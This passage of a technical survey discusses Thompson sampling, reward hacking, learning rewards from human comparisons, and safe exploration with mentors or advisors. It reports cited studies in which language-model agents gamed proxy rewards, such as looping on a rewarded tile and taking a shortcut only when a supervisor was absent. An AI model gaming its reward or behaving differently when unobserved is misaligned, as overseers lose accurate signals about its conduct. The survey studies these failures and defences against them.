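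Repeated choices also increase the risk, because an agent with a 1% chance of taking an exploit at each step will almost certainly take it within 1,000 steps. *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, warns that correlations between episodes can multiply the harm. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it still assumes that the unknown cost is small on average under the reference distribution.

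Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score, similarly limits selection. If one answer in a thousand is an exploit with the top score, the method returns an exploit 1% of the time with N = 10 and 63% of the time with N = 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of atypical answers. The penalty helps only if answers that exploit the score are atypical.

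### Uncertainty that proxy data cannot remove

An agent can also allow that its measure may be wrong. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the second arm's reports are accurate, so that the arm's true average is 0.8, and a 30% chance that the arm is an exploit with a true average of 0.3. Both hypotheses predict the same reports, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities at 70% and 30% however many reports the agent sees.

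This uncertainty keeps Thompson sampling random without making it cautious. The agent pulls the second arm in about 70% of rounds forever, and if that arm is an exploit, it loses an average of 0.28 per round. An agent that maximises expected true reward would value the second arm at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 and always choose the honest arm. If it were 90% sure, instead of 70%, that the second arm was not an exploit, it would value that arm at 0.75 and always choose it. A different kind of evidence, such as human judgments of the true outcome, can distinguish the hypotheses. If the arm is an exploit, nine or ten reliable judgments would typically reduce the 70% to about 1%.

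Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, derive such uncertainty from the way designers choose rewards. Their robot treats the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if that proxy leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training),

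where β expresses how skilled the robot takes the designer to be. Combining this with a prior gives a posterior over true rewards.

Suppose a designer tests a robot on maps with only grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. A reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour on the test maps, so the designer's proxy reward does not show which one the designer wants. Driving over lava would not show this either, because the robot would observe only the proxy reward.

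Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent gains nothing from uncertainty about the reward function if it maximises expected reward, because it then acts as if the average reward function were certainly true. If lava is equally likely to be good or bad, the average penalty is zero and the robot takes any shortcut across it. Their robot instead draws several reward functions from the posterior and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. A robot using Thompson sampling would act on a single draw, so it would take the shortcut whenever that draw did not penalise lava.

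In the experiments, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that treated the proxy reward as the true reward. In a version that models reward hacking, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but one of them registered lava as the target. The cautious robot went to the real target, where the readings matched. The robot avoided lava less reliably when it had to classify terrain first, because it could mistake lava for a target. The method also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, and it needs a set of possible rewards that includes a reasonable approximation of the true one.

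### Discounting the reward and planning for the worst case

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives a reward less weight when several value estimates disagree about it or when human ratings of it vary. In gridworlds and robot-control tasks with simulated raters, the method reduced reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods. It kept safety violations near zero when the ratings had 10% to 30% noise.

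The method assumes that larger errors in the reward come with more uncertainty. The exploit arm violates this assumption. After thousands of pulls, all the estimates of its proxy reward are 0.8, and raters who apply the same wrong measure agree with them. The method would therefore not discount the reward.

Checking more of a system's usual behaviour can also miss the problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies an automatic judge that is accurate on a language model's typical answers but overrates a few rare ones. In tests on clinical notes and flattering answers, correcting the judge with expert labels on the model's own samples did not stop reward hacking, but labels on a different, specially chosen set of samples reduced it.

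Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do not require the agent to recognise which rewards are doubtful. They assume a known correlation r between proxy and true reward under a reference policy, and choose the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with it. If the proxy is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the agent maximises

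r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its choices depart from the reference policy's.

In the earlier three-arm example with a correlation of 0.98, the policy that maximises this expression pulls the honest arm in about 98% of rounds and the exploit in 2%. It earns a true reward of 0.69, compared with 0.45 for the reference policy and 0.3 for an agent that maximises the proxy. The reference policy pulls the exploit so rarely that the correlation provides little information about that arm, and the penalty accounts for this. If the designer wrongly set r to 1, the penalty would vanish and the agent would choose the exploit every time.

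Liu and colleagues compared their method with the one from *Correlated Proxies*, which also penalises departures from a reference policy. Across five environments, their method earned more under worst-case rewards. It also earned more on average and varied less over a wide range of correlations. Neither their experiments nor Singha's test Thompson sampling.

### Language models in gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text tasks for language models. The models saw the grid and the available actions but no description of the goal. In some tasks, the observed reward differed from a hidden reward that measured what the designers wanted.

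Reward hacking appeared even without training on these tasks. In a task where a penalty applies only while a supervisor is present, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28 and a hidden reward of 13. In a boat race, it stepped back and forth over one rewarded arrow tile instead of completing laps.

One objection is that the models did not know what to do. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48 without that instruction. A high hidden reward did not always indicate safe intentions. In a task about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

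Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The training method compares several attempts at a task and reinforces the more successful ones. In the boat race, the two largest models reached an observed reward of about 22, but their hidden reward ended near 0. In the supervisor task, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25.

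More exploration did not solve the problem. Prompts that told the model to consider unexplored regions only delayed the unsafe shortcut in the supervisor task. Showing it ten past steps instead of two made no difference, and neither did a training method that gave credit to individual steps. Entropy regularisation, which rewards randomness in the model's output, had no effect on the exploits at a strength of 0.01 and made the output incoherent at 0.1.

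These experiments do not test Thompson sampling either, and they add a different kind of randomness. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the models needed to stick to a different route for a whole episode, while entropy regularisation only varies individual word choices. An agent that drew one hypothesis and followed it throughout an episode would explore more in the way they describe. This might help in the boat race, where completing laps gives up to about 50 in observed reward, more than twice what the exploit gives. It would not fix the supervisor task, because the shortcut carries no penalty in observed reward when the supervisor is absent, and better exploration would only make the agent more certain that the shortcut increases observed reward.

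## Learning the reward from human judgments

An agent that learns only from a proxy reward cannot discover that the proxy is wrong. People can correct it, but their judgments take time and money, so the agent must decide when to ask. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) introduce the problem with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie unsure what the king wanted could have asked whether he meant food too. Van Roy argues that when preferences and the environment are complex, nobody can collect enough data in advance to rule out a badly wrong reward function. The agent therefore has to keep learning about the reward while it acts, especially when uncertainty about the reward makes a decision risky.

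In a simple model of learning the reward from human judgments, Thompson sampling never requests a judgment, although it seems well suited to the problem because it explores more when it is less certain.

### A bandit problem with questions

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) defines the bandit alignment problem, in which an agent can either pull an arm or ask a person about their preferences. The agent sees outcomes and answers but never its reward. Earlier models of this kind assumed that the agent already understood its environment, but here it must learn about both the environment and the person.

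In their main example, pulling arm a produces outcome 1 with an unknown probability φₐ and outcome 0 otherwise. The person values outcome 1 on that arm at θₐ and outcome 0 at 1 − θₐ, where θₐ is also unknown and lies between 0 and 1. The expected reward of pulling the arm is therefore

φₐθₐ + (1 − φₐ)(1 − θₐ).

Each arm has a matching question, which the person answers "yes" with probability θₐ. Asking the question gives the agent a reward of −1. The agent starts with a uniform prior over every φₐ and θₐ.

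Suppose an arm produces outcome 1 in 90% of pulls. Its expected reward is 0.74 if θₐ is 0.8, but only 0.26 if θₐ is 0.2. The agent can learn the 90% rate by pulling the arm, but it can learn which expected reward is correct only from the person's answers.

### Why Thompson sampling never asks

Each round of Thompson sampling goes as follows.

1. The agent draws a value for every φₐ and θₐ from its posterior.
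2. Whatever the draw, every arm has an expected reward of at least 0 and every question has a reward of −1.
3. The agent therefore pulls an arm.
4. The outcome changes its beliefs about φₐ for that arm, but not its beliefs about any θₐ.
5. It starts the next round knowing no more about the person than before.

Asking a question has zero probability of being the best action, so an agent that chooses actions in proportion to that probability never asks. Reducing the penalty for asking from 1 to 0.01 would not help, because asking would still earn less reward than every arm. UCB never asks either, because it takes only actions that could plausibly be the best.

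Jeon and Van Roy state that Thompson sampling pulls all the arms equally often in this problem. This is exactly true only while the agent's beliefs about the arms are symmetric. If the agent has learned that three arms produce outcome 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, it pulls the first in 46% of rounds and each of the others in 27%, because a more predictable arm can be better (or worse) by a wider margin. The conclusion still holds, because every arm has an expected reward of 0.5 as long as the agent knows nothing about θₐ.

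With 16 arms, the best one has an expected reward of about 0.80 on average, so Thompson sampling loses about 0.30 per round, or 300,000 over a million rounds. The agent would give up 240 in reward by asking ten questions about each arm instead of pulling arms in those rounds. If the answers closed only half of the 0.30 gap, the agent would recover that loss in 1,600 rounds.

### Weighing regret against information

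A designer could make the agent ask on a schedule, but a fixed rate of questions also leads to linear regret, because each question adds at least 1 to the regret. One question every 100 rounds adds at least 10,000 over a million rounds. The designer could instead put all the questions at the start. Jeon and Van Roy call this "explore then exploit" and compare it to the current practice of training a model on human feedback and then deploying it. However long the initial period is, there is some chance that the agent ends it preferring the wrong arm, and it then cannot correct the mistake.

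Information-directed sampling compares the cost of an action with what the agent expects to learn from it. In each round, it chooses the action probabilities that minimise the information ratio,

(expected regret in this round)² / (expected information gained in this round).

The agent computes both quantities from its posterior. Information here means the expected reduction in uncertainty about all the φₐ and θₐ, measured with logarithms. The agent can always achieve the minimum by randomizing over at most two actions.

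Suppose the agent has pulled its favourite arm 100 times but has never asked about it. Another pull has an expected regret of 0.3 and yields about 0.005 units of information. A question has an expected regret of 1.8 and yields 0.193. Information-directed sampling minimises the ratio of squared expected regret to information. That ratio is 18 for always pulling and about 17 for always asking, but it falls to 8.3 if the agent asks 15% of the time, so the agent does that. Once the agent has also received 100 answers about the arm, another question yields no more information than another pull and has a higher expected regret, so the agent stops asking.

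Jeon and Van Roy prove the following bounds, where T is the number of rounds and K is the number of actions, counting both arms and questions.

| Method | When it asks | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Never | At least proportional to T |
| Explore then exploit | Only at the start | At least of order K + T |
| Information-directed sampling | When the information justifies the cost | At most √(33 ln(4T)) × K^(3/4) × T^(3/4) |

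The last bound is sublinear but very loose. With 16 arms and 16 questions, it comes to 9.5 million after a million rounds, although no agent could lose more than 2 million in that time. Averaged per round, the bound drops below Thompson sampling's loss of 0.30 only after about four trillion rounds.

The proof compares information-directed sampling with a modified version of Thompson sampling, which draws an arm as usual but has a small probability of asking about that arm instead of pulling it. For 32 actions and a million rounds, that probability is about 0.6%. The underlying theorem holds for any agent, so the modified version satisfies the same bound. Thompson sampling can therefore learn in this problem if a separate rule determines when it asks and makes asking less frequent in longer games.

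In simulations with 16 arms, averaged over ten random problems, the regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly as √T, much better than the bound. Two explore-then-exploit agents tried every arm 100 or 500 times before they stopped exploring. At the average losses above, that exploration alone would lose about 3,400 or 17,000. Their regret kept growing linearly afterwards because they had not always found the best arm. Jeon and Van Roy did not simulate Thompson sampling itself.

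### Choosing which responses to compare

Thompson sampling avoids this failure when every action produces a human judgment, as is usually the case when developers collect feedback on language models. A person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developer has already decided to pay for that judgment, so the agent only has to choose which two responses to show.

The reward model in this case is a neural network trained on human judgments. It gives each response a score r, and the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers the first response with probability

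1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

A difference of 1 in the scores means a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 means 95%.

Researchers approximate the posterior over such networks with an ensemble. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues attached ten small networks, or heads, to the last layer of Google's Gemini Nano language model. The heads start from different random weights, and a penalty keeps each close to its starting point, so they continue to disagree where there is little data. To draw from the approximate posterior, the agent picks one head at random. In *Thomas* (2023), Truong, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a substitute that needs less computation, which trains one new, randomly initialised network in each iteration and treats it as the draw. They tested it only on synthetic functions.

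Dwaracherla and colleagues select pairs of responses by double Thompson sampling. The language model generates 100 candidate responses to a prompt. The agent picks a head at random and takes the response that head scores highest. It then keeps picking heads until one scores a different response highest, or takes a random candidate after 30 failed attempts. If six heads score response A highest, three score B highest and one scores C highest, the agent compares A with B 71% of the time, A with C 22% and B with C 8%. The approximation is coarse because ten heads cannot represent a 1% chance that a response is best. Either no head scores such a response highest, or at least one does and the response gets at least 10% of the draws.

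Randomly chosen pairs took 30,000 comparisons to reach a quality that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. Double Thompson sampling also beat "infomax", a rule that picks the pair on which the heads' predictions disagree most. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses that the agent had already learned were poor.

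### Good responses or informative comparisons

Double Thompson sampling tends to show people two good responses, which suits users who want good answers. Paid annotators can look at bad ones too. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses Thompson sampling to choose both responses for users, but only the first for annotators. It chooses the annotators' second response to maximise the heads' disagreement about which of the two is better. Its agent also updates the language model as comparisons come in, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues only selected among the responses of a fixed model.

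On a summarisation task, the first rule showed the best responses during learning, and the second produced a better final model from the same number of comparisons. With language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the annotator version needed between a half and a fifth as many comparisons as the same kind of online training without active selection.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found a much larger gap between showing good responses and collecting useful data. They had 30 language models write the candidates and another model judge them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the pairs each rule selected and tested it on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction-following, factual accuracy and general response quality. They also trained a separate reward model on each set of pairs.

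| How the pair is chosen | Average gain on the four benchmarks | Gain on a reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Reversed double Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |

The reversed rule takes the best response under one draw from the posterior and the worst under another. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the quality difference between the two responses. Double Thompson sampling found good responses, but the trained model learns little from a comparison between two good ones. With the reversed rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better benchmark results than 60,000 random ones. The size of the advantage depends on the training method, since random pairs and double Thompson sampling did considerably better under two other methods when there was enough data.

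*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as the 2024 result, also moves away from Thompson sampling. From 16 responses, it selects the pair on which its 100 heads disagree most. The paper calls this information-directed exploration, but the method doesn't weigh regret against information. It is essentially the infomax rule that performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. It probably works better now partly because the language model improves during training, so fewer of the 16 candidates are poor responses that waste a comparison.

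With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their 9-billion-parameter model matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. Only part of this tenfold saving came from the choice of pairs, since continual updates to the language model also helped. The thousandfold saving they project for a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

### What the savings measure

None of these four studies collected new human judgments during its experiments. In three of them, the judge that supplied the training feedback also scored the results.

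| Study | Source of feedback | What measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | A reward model based on Gemini Pro | The same reward model |
| Liu and colleagues | A separately trained reward model | The same reward model |
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same reward model |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model acting as judge | Outside benchmarks |

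Liu and colleagues' method again did best when they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so the result does not depend on one particular judge. However, GPT-4o-mini supplied the feedback in that test too.

The first three studies therefore measure how quickly an agent learns which responses its judge prefers. This is a fair test of exploration, because the agent has to infer those preferences from the judge's choices. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues made the task harder by using a judge much larger than the agent's reward model and making the judge's choices partly random. They also scored their agents on prompts not used in training. But none of this can reveal an error in the judge. The judge that Dwaracherla and colleagues used picks the response that people preferred in about 75% of test cases. Some of the remaining 25% is ordinary disagreement between people, but if some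 of it is a consistent bias toward, say, confident wrong answers, a more efficient agent will learn to give such answers sooner and its measured score will rise.

The benchmarks in the fourth study are more independent, especially the mathematics problems, which have correct answers. Double Thompson sampling gained 0.011 on these, while random pairs gained 0.024. That doesn't prove the earlier success came from flaws in the judge, because Melikidze and colleagues also trained their models differently.

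### Exploiting one head's errors

A reward model always overrates some responses, and an agent that searches for the highest score tends to find them. Suppose 100 responses are equally good and each head's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. A single head then overrates its top-scoring response by about 2.5 on average. If the agent averages the scores of ten heads before it chooses, the overestimate drops to 0.8. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces reward hacking and derives a rate of convergence for it.

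Thompson sampling gives up this protection because each choice relies on one head. If one head in ten greatly overrates a bad response, the other nine may outweigh the error in the average, but Thompson sampling picks that response in about a tenth of its draws. This is useful while people are giving feedback, since they will usually prefer the other response and their choice corrects the head, but it becomes harmful once feedback stops and the agent keeps acting on the error. An agent could therefore sample from the heads to choose which responses to ask people about, and average the heads to choose which response to deliver.

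Dwaracherla and colleagues' results give some support to the first half of this. They tested each agent by having its own reward model pick the best of 100 responses, so any response the model overrated relative to the judge would lower the result. Double Thompson sampling did best on that test. In one example, the judge preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Both the Thompson sampling agent and an agent with a single reward model favoured the wrong one at some point. The Thompson sampling agent was still uncertain enough to recover, but the other agent never did.

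### Errors that every head shares

Averaging helps much less when the heads make the same mistakes. If half of the error variance in the example above is common to all heads, the winning response is overrated by about 1.9 with ten heads and 1.8 with infinitely many. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about automatic judges trained on related data, where adding judges increases the number of votes more than the amount of information.

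Heads attached to one language model are especially likely to share errors, because they all receive the same representation of a response. If the language model represents a correct proof and a plausible wrong one almost identically, no head can easily separate them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final training stage, and that both did better than single reward models. But even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because their members all made similar errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that also adjusted weights inside the language model resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of separate heads. The exploration studies above use separate heads because they need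 little compute.

How much a shared error matters depends on its direction and on whether the people giving feedback share it.

| Shared error | Double Thompson sampling | Choosing the pair with most disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All heads overrate a response, but people see the flaw | Shows the response often, so people can correct it | May never show it, because the heads agree |
| All heads underrate a good response | Rarely or never shows it | May never show it |
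| Both heads and people overrate a response | Reinforces the error | Reinforces the error if it asks |

Thompson sampling therefore has an advantage when all the heads overrate a response and people do not. It sends people responses that might be best, even when the heads agree on them, whereas a rule based on disagreement can miss an error that all the heads share. The advantage disappears if a model that overrates the same responses replaces the people.

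*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a language model to solve mathematics problems using the verdicts of several other models as its reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges approved even when the solution was wrong. The experiment did not use Thompson sampling, but drawing one judge at random would have helped little, since most of them would have approved the same wrong solutions.

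All the heads can also be wrong because they interpret human choices in the same way. Van Roy describes what happens when people prefer something for what it leads to and the reward model treats it as valuable in itself. Suppose an agent waits 100 rounds on average, passes through an intermediate step with a reward of −1, reaches a goal worth 20, and starts again. It earns about 0.19 per round. Because people like to see the agent getting close to the goal, the reward model may learn a reward of 1 for the intermediate step instead of −1. Staying at that step then appears to earn 1 per round, while continuing to the goal appears to earn only 0.21, so the agent stays and receives a true reward of −1 in every round.

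Something similar happened in a 2017 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to fetch a key. An agent trained on human comparisons of short clips stopped at the top of the ladder. Adding more heads or comparisons would not fix this if every head assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it. Van Roy's notes describe an alternative that adds the expected future reward to each clip's score and learns both parts from people's choices.

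## Exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

Human judgments can correct an agent only while it can still change course. Bandit theory assumes it always can, because every arm remains available after a bad choice, but an agent can't try again after a wrecked spacecraft or a failed operation.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example in which an agent chooses between actions a and b. In one possible environment, a earns 1 every time and b leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions swap roles. Trying either action once reveals which environment the agent is in, but if the agent chose the wrong action, it is already trapped. Every algorithm therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two environments. If both are equally likely, any agent earns on average 5,000 less over 10,000 rounds than one that always takes the right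 action.

### Thompson sampling in general environments

In a general environment, the result of an action can depend on everything that happened before it, so a hypothesis must predict the next observation and reward from the whole history. Leike and colleagues extend Thompson sampling to any set of such environments that can be put in a numbered list, provided each has a prior probability above zero.

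1. The agent draws an environment from its posterior.
2. It follows the policy that is best in that environment for one planning horizon.
3. It updates the posterior on what it saw and draws again.

The planning horizon is the number of rounds that carry nearly all the weight the agent gives to future reward. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, 99% of the weight lies in the next 459 rounds. The agent keeps one draw for that long because some plans yield reward only at the end. A robot that redrew at every step might set out for a distant charger, turn back after the next draw, and never get there.

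The value of a policy is the expected future reward from the agent's current position, weighted in this way and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues prove that if the true environment is in the set, the average gap between the best possible value and the agent's value shrinks to zero. The posterior probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and seeing the results of the policy that is best for that environment. Hypotheses that predict those results badly lose probability. If a false hypothesis predicts that some other policy would do better, the agent eventually draws that hypothesis, tries the policy and sees whether it does.

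This convergence has no guaranteed rate, and the agent can keep making mistakes forever as long as they become rare. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, a two-step path to a high reward might open at some unknown time. Thompson sampling keeps going back to check, and it loses reward on every visit if the path never opens.

A guarantee on regret needs a further assumption, which Leike and colleagues call recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the best policy from the start and another behaves as badly as possible until round t. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the best values they can achieve from then on shrinks to zero as t grows. Under this assumption, and some conditions on how the agent weights future reward, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret.

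Whether an environment is recoverable depends on how rewards are weighted over time. Suppose a mistake always takes 100 rounds without reward to repair, after which the agent can earn the maximum again. If each round counts 1% less than the last, the agent loses 63% of the remaining value whenever it makes the mistake, so the environment is not recoverable. Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^(−√t)/√t, under which the planning horizon grows with time. With these weights, the agent loses 39% of the remaining value if it makes the mistake in round 10,000, and 5% in round one million.

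Kosoy's example is not recoverable under any weighting, yet the theorem about values still holds there, because a trapped agent and the best policy from inside the trap both earn 0, so the gap between them is zero. Leike and colleagues warn that once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as optimal. They add that an agent with such a guarantee has to explore every trap, because one of them might contain a hidden treasure.

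### Destroyed or incapacitated

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this remark into a theorem with three premises.

1. **The guarantee.** In every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, the agent's value approaches the best value available from its current position, with probability 1.
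2. **No heaven.** In the true environment, the agent's value does not approach the maximum. It may earn the maximum reward infinitely often, but not in nearly every round from some point on.
3. **Continuing danger.** Recognisable occasions keep arising on which some fixed course of action would destroy the agent with at least a certain probability, such as 1%.

It follows that the agent is destroyed with probability 1. If the third premise is false, then after some point the agent never again has a recognisable chance of being destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity to become unable to destroy itself.

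The proof shows that the agent tries everything. Suppose it took some dangerous action only five times. Consider a second environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth attempt, after which every reward is the maximum. A program can calculate this environment too, so the guarantee covers it. The agent would see the same data in both environments and behave the same way, so it would never make the sixth attempt. Its value in the second environment would stay below the maximum, even though one more attempt would raise it to 1, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore try the action infinitely often. For a course of action that lasts several rounds, the proof adds one round at a time. With a 1% chance of destruction per attempt, an agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

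The theorem holds for any event, good or bad, so Cohen and colleagues don't have to define what "destroyed" means.

Whether the result covers Thompson sampling is less clear than they suggest. They prove a second version for agents whose gap only has to vanish when averaged over time, with the danger present in a lasting share of rounds, and they list Thompson sampling among those agents. But Leike and colleagues proved a different kind of convergence for Thompson sampling and explicitly left open whether its time-averaged gap vanishes.

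If a dangerous action is always available, the result follows without settling that question. Suppose an agent considers a hypothesis that is wrong only about jumping off a cliff, which it predicts will lead to maximum reward forever. Until the agent jumps, this hypothesis and the true one predict the same data, so no evidence can change the ratio between their probabilities. If that ratio starts at one to a thousand and the agent is otherwise nearly sure of the truth, it has about a 0.1% chance of jumping on each draw and a 63% chance of jumping at least once in a thousand draws. If it survives, there is another hypothesis under which the second jump leads to maximum reward, and so on.

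One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he would never know. A Thompson sampling agent with a prior over all computable environments would eventually make the jump.

### How much the theorem rules out

A natural response is to give up the guarantee and plan by expected reward. The Bayes-optimal agent may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to that time never coming. Each round counts 10% less than the last. Trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59, so the agent tries it. After a failed attempt in round 100, the agent assigns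 a 99% probability to the action never giving a reward. Another attempt would have an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. Thompson sampling would go on testing the action in up to 1% of its draws.

A Bayes-optimal agent trades learning against safety, but its caution comes entirely from its prior. Almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, including policies that explore recklessly and policies that never try anything, so nothing ensures that the agent strikes the right balance.

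The theorem's first premise also seems too demanding, because real agents don't need to do well in every computable universe, such as ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow. An agent that has ruled out every hypothesis on which jumping off the cliff is rewarded has no reason to jump. But it has to rule them out before it has any evidence from jumping, and people who say that physics will not change tomorrow are very confident, not certain. When the doubt is more realistic, as with an untested technology, the agent must still choose between not knowing and risking disaster.

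People do explore safely in a more ordinary sense. Someone trying a new dish may have no idea whether they will like it but be quite sure it won't kill them. An agent with a good enough model could do the same, being optimistic where discovering an error would do little harm and pessimistic elsewhere. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that such an agent will leave some good options undiscovered. The agent would still need some source of knowledge about what is harmless.

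Cohen and colleagues leave all exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, maximises expected reward but lets the mentor act when it expects to learn a lot from watching. They prove that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor falls to zero.

They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where dispensers gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 in every round after an agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Thompson sampling, two other exploring agents and the mentor itself, while handing control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The exploring agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Assuming a mentor who knows every trap is generous,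 but the test shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task. Mentee's own choices have no safety guarantee, since it can still walk into a trap it wrongly believes is harmless.

### Delegating when an action might be unsafe

Kosoy's design keeps Thompson sampling and adds a check before every action. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how often an advisor would take each action in each state. As in Leike and colleagues' algorithm, the agent draws a hypothesis and follows its best policy for a fixed number of rounds. But it takes an action only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action too. Otherwise the agent delegates, which means that the advisor chooses the action and the agent watches.

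No algorithm can solve the example with actions a and b unaided, but an agent with an advisor can. The advisor takes only a in the first environment and only b in the second. Whichever environment the agent draws, the advisor would never take the action recommended for it in the other environment, so the agent delegates. The advisor's choice reveals which environment is real, and the agent can act alone after that one delegation.

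If the agent waited for complete certainty, it might delegate for a very long time. It therefore discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, accepting a small risk of discarding the true one. With N hypotheses, this risk is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% for ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.1%.

Kosoy requires the advisor to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with a probability above some ε. A sane advisor may still perform badly. For example, someone who picks arms at random is sane in an ordinary bandit problem, where no action is a trap. Always delegating to the advisor would therefore be safe but could lose reward in every round.

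Under these assumptions, regret grows as the 3/4 power of the planning horizon, and the typical number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the horizon. Ignoring constants, an agent delegates about 10 times over 10,000 rounds and about 100 times over 100 million. The constants are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound gives no information until the horizon exceeds about 32 million rounds, even with the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1.

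### Pessimism over the leading hypotheses

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that collects hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these hypotheses. This approach doesn't require a finite list of hypotheses or a fully observed state.

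Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.7. The agent is 99% sure that an unfamiliar action gives 0.8, but assigns a 1% chance to it leading to a reward of 0 forever. Thompson sampling takes the unfamiliar action in 99% of its draws. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent also takes it, because the favourable hypothesis alone covers more than 95% of the probability. With β = 0.995, it must consider both hypotheses, so it assumes the worst case of 0 and stays with the familiar action.

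An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so a mentor sometimes acts for it. Cohen and Hutter use Thompson sampling to decide when the mentor takes over. The agent samples one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor, then calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that environment. It hands over control if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the mentor's value is 0.8 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the agent hands over 15% of the time. It also hands over whenever every policy has a worst-case value of 0. If the sampled hypotheses overestimate the mentor, the agent uses some of the mentor's time. In ordinary Thompson sampling, a sample that overestimates an action can lead the agent into a situation it cannot escape.

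Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any event that a program can recognise within the limits on computing time and memory that define the agent's set of hypotheses. Then

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

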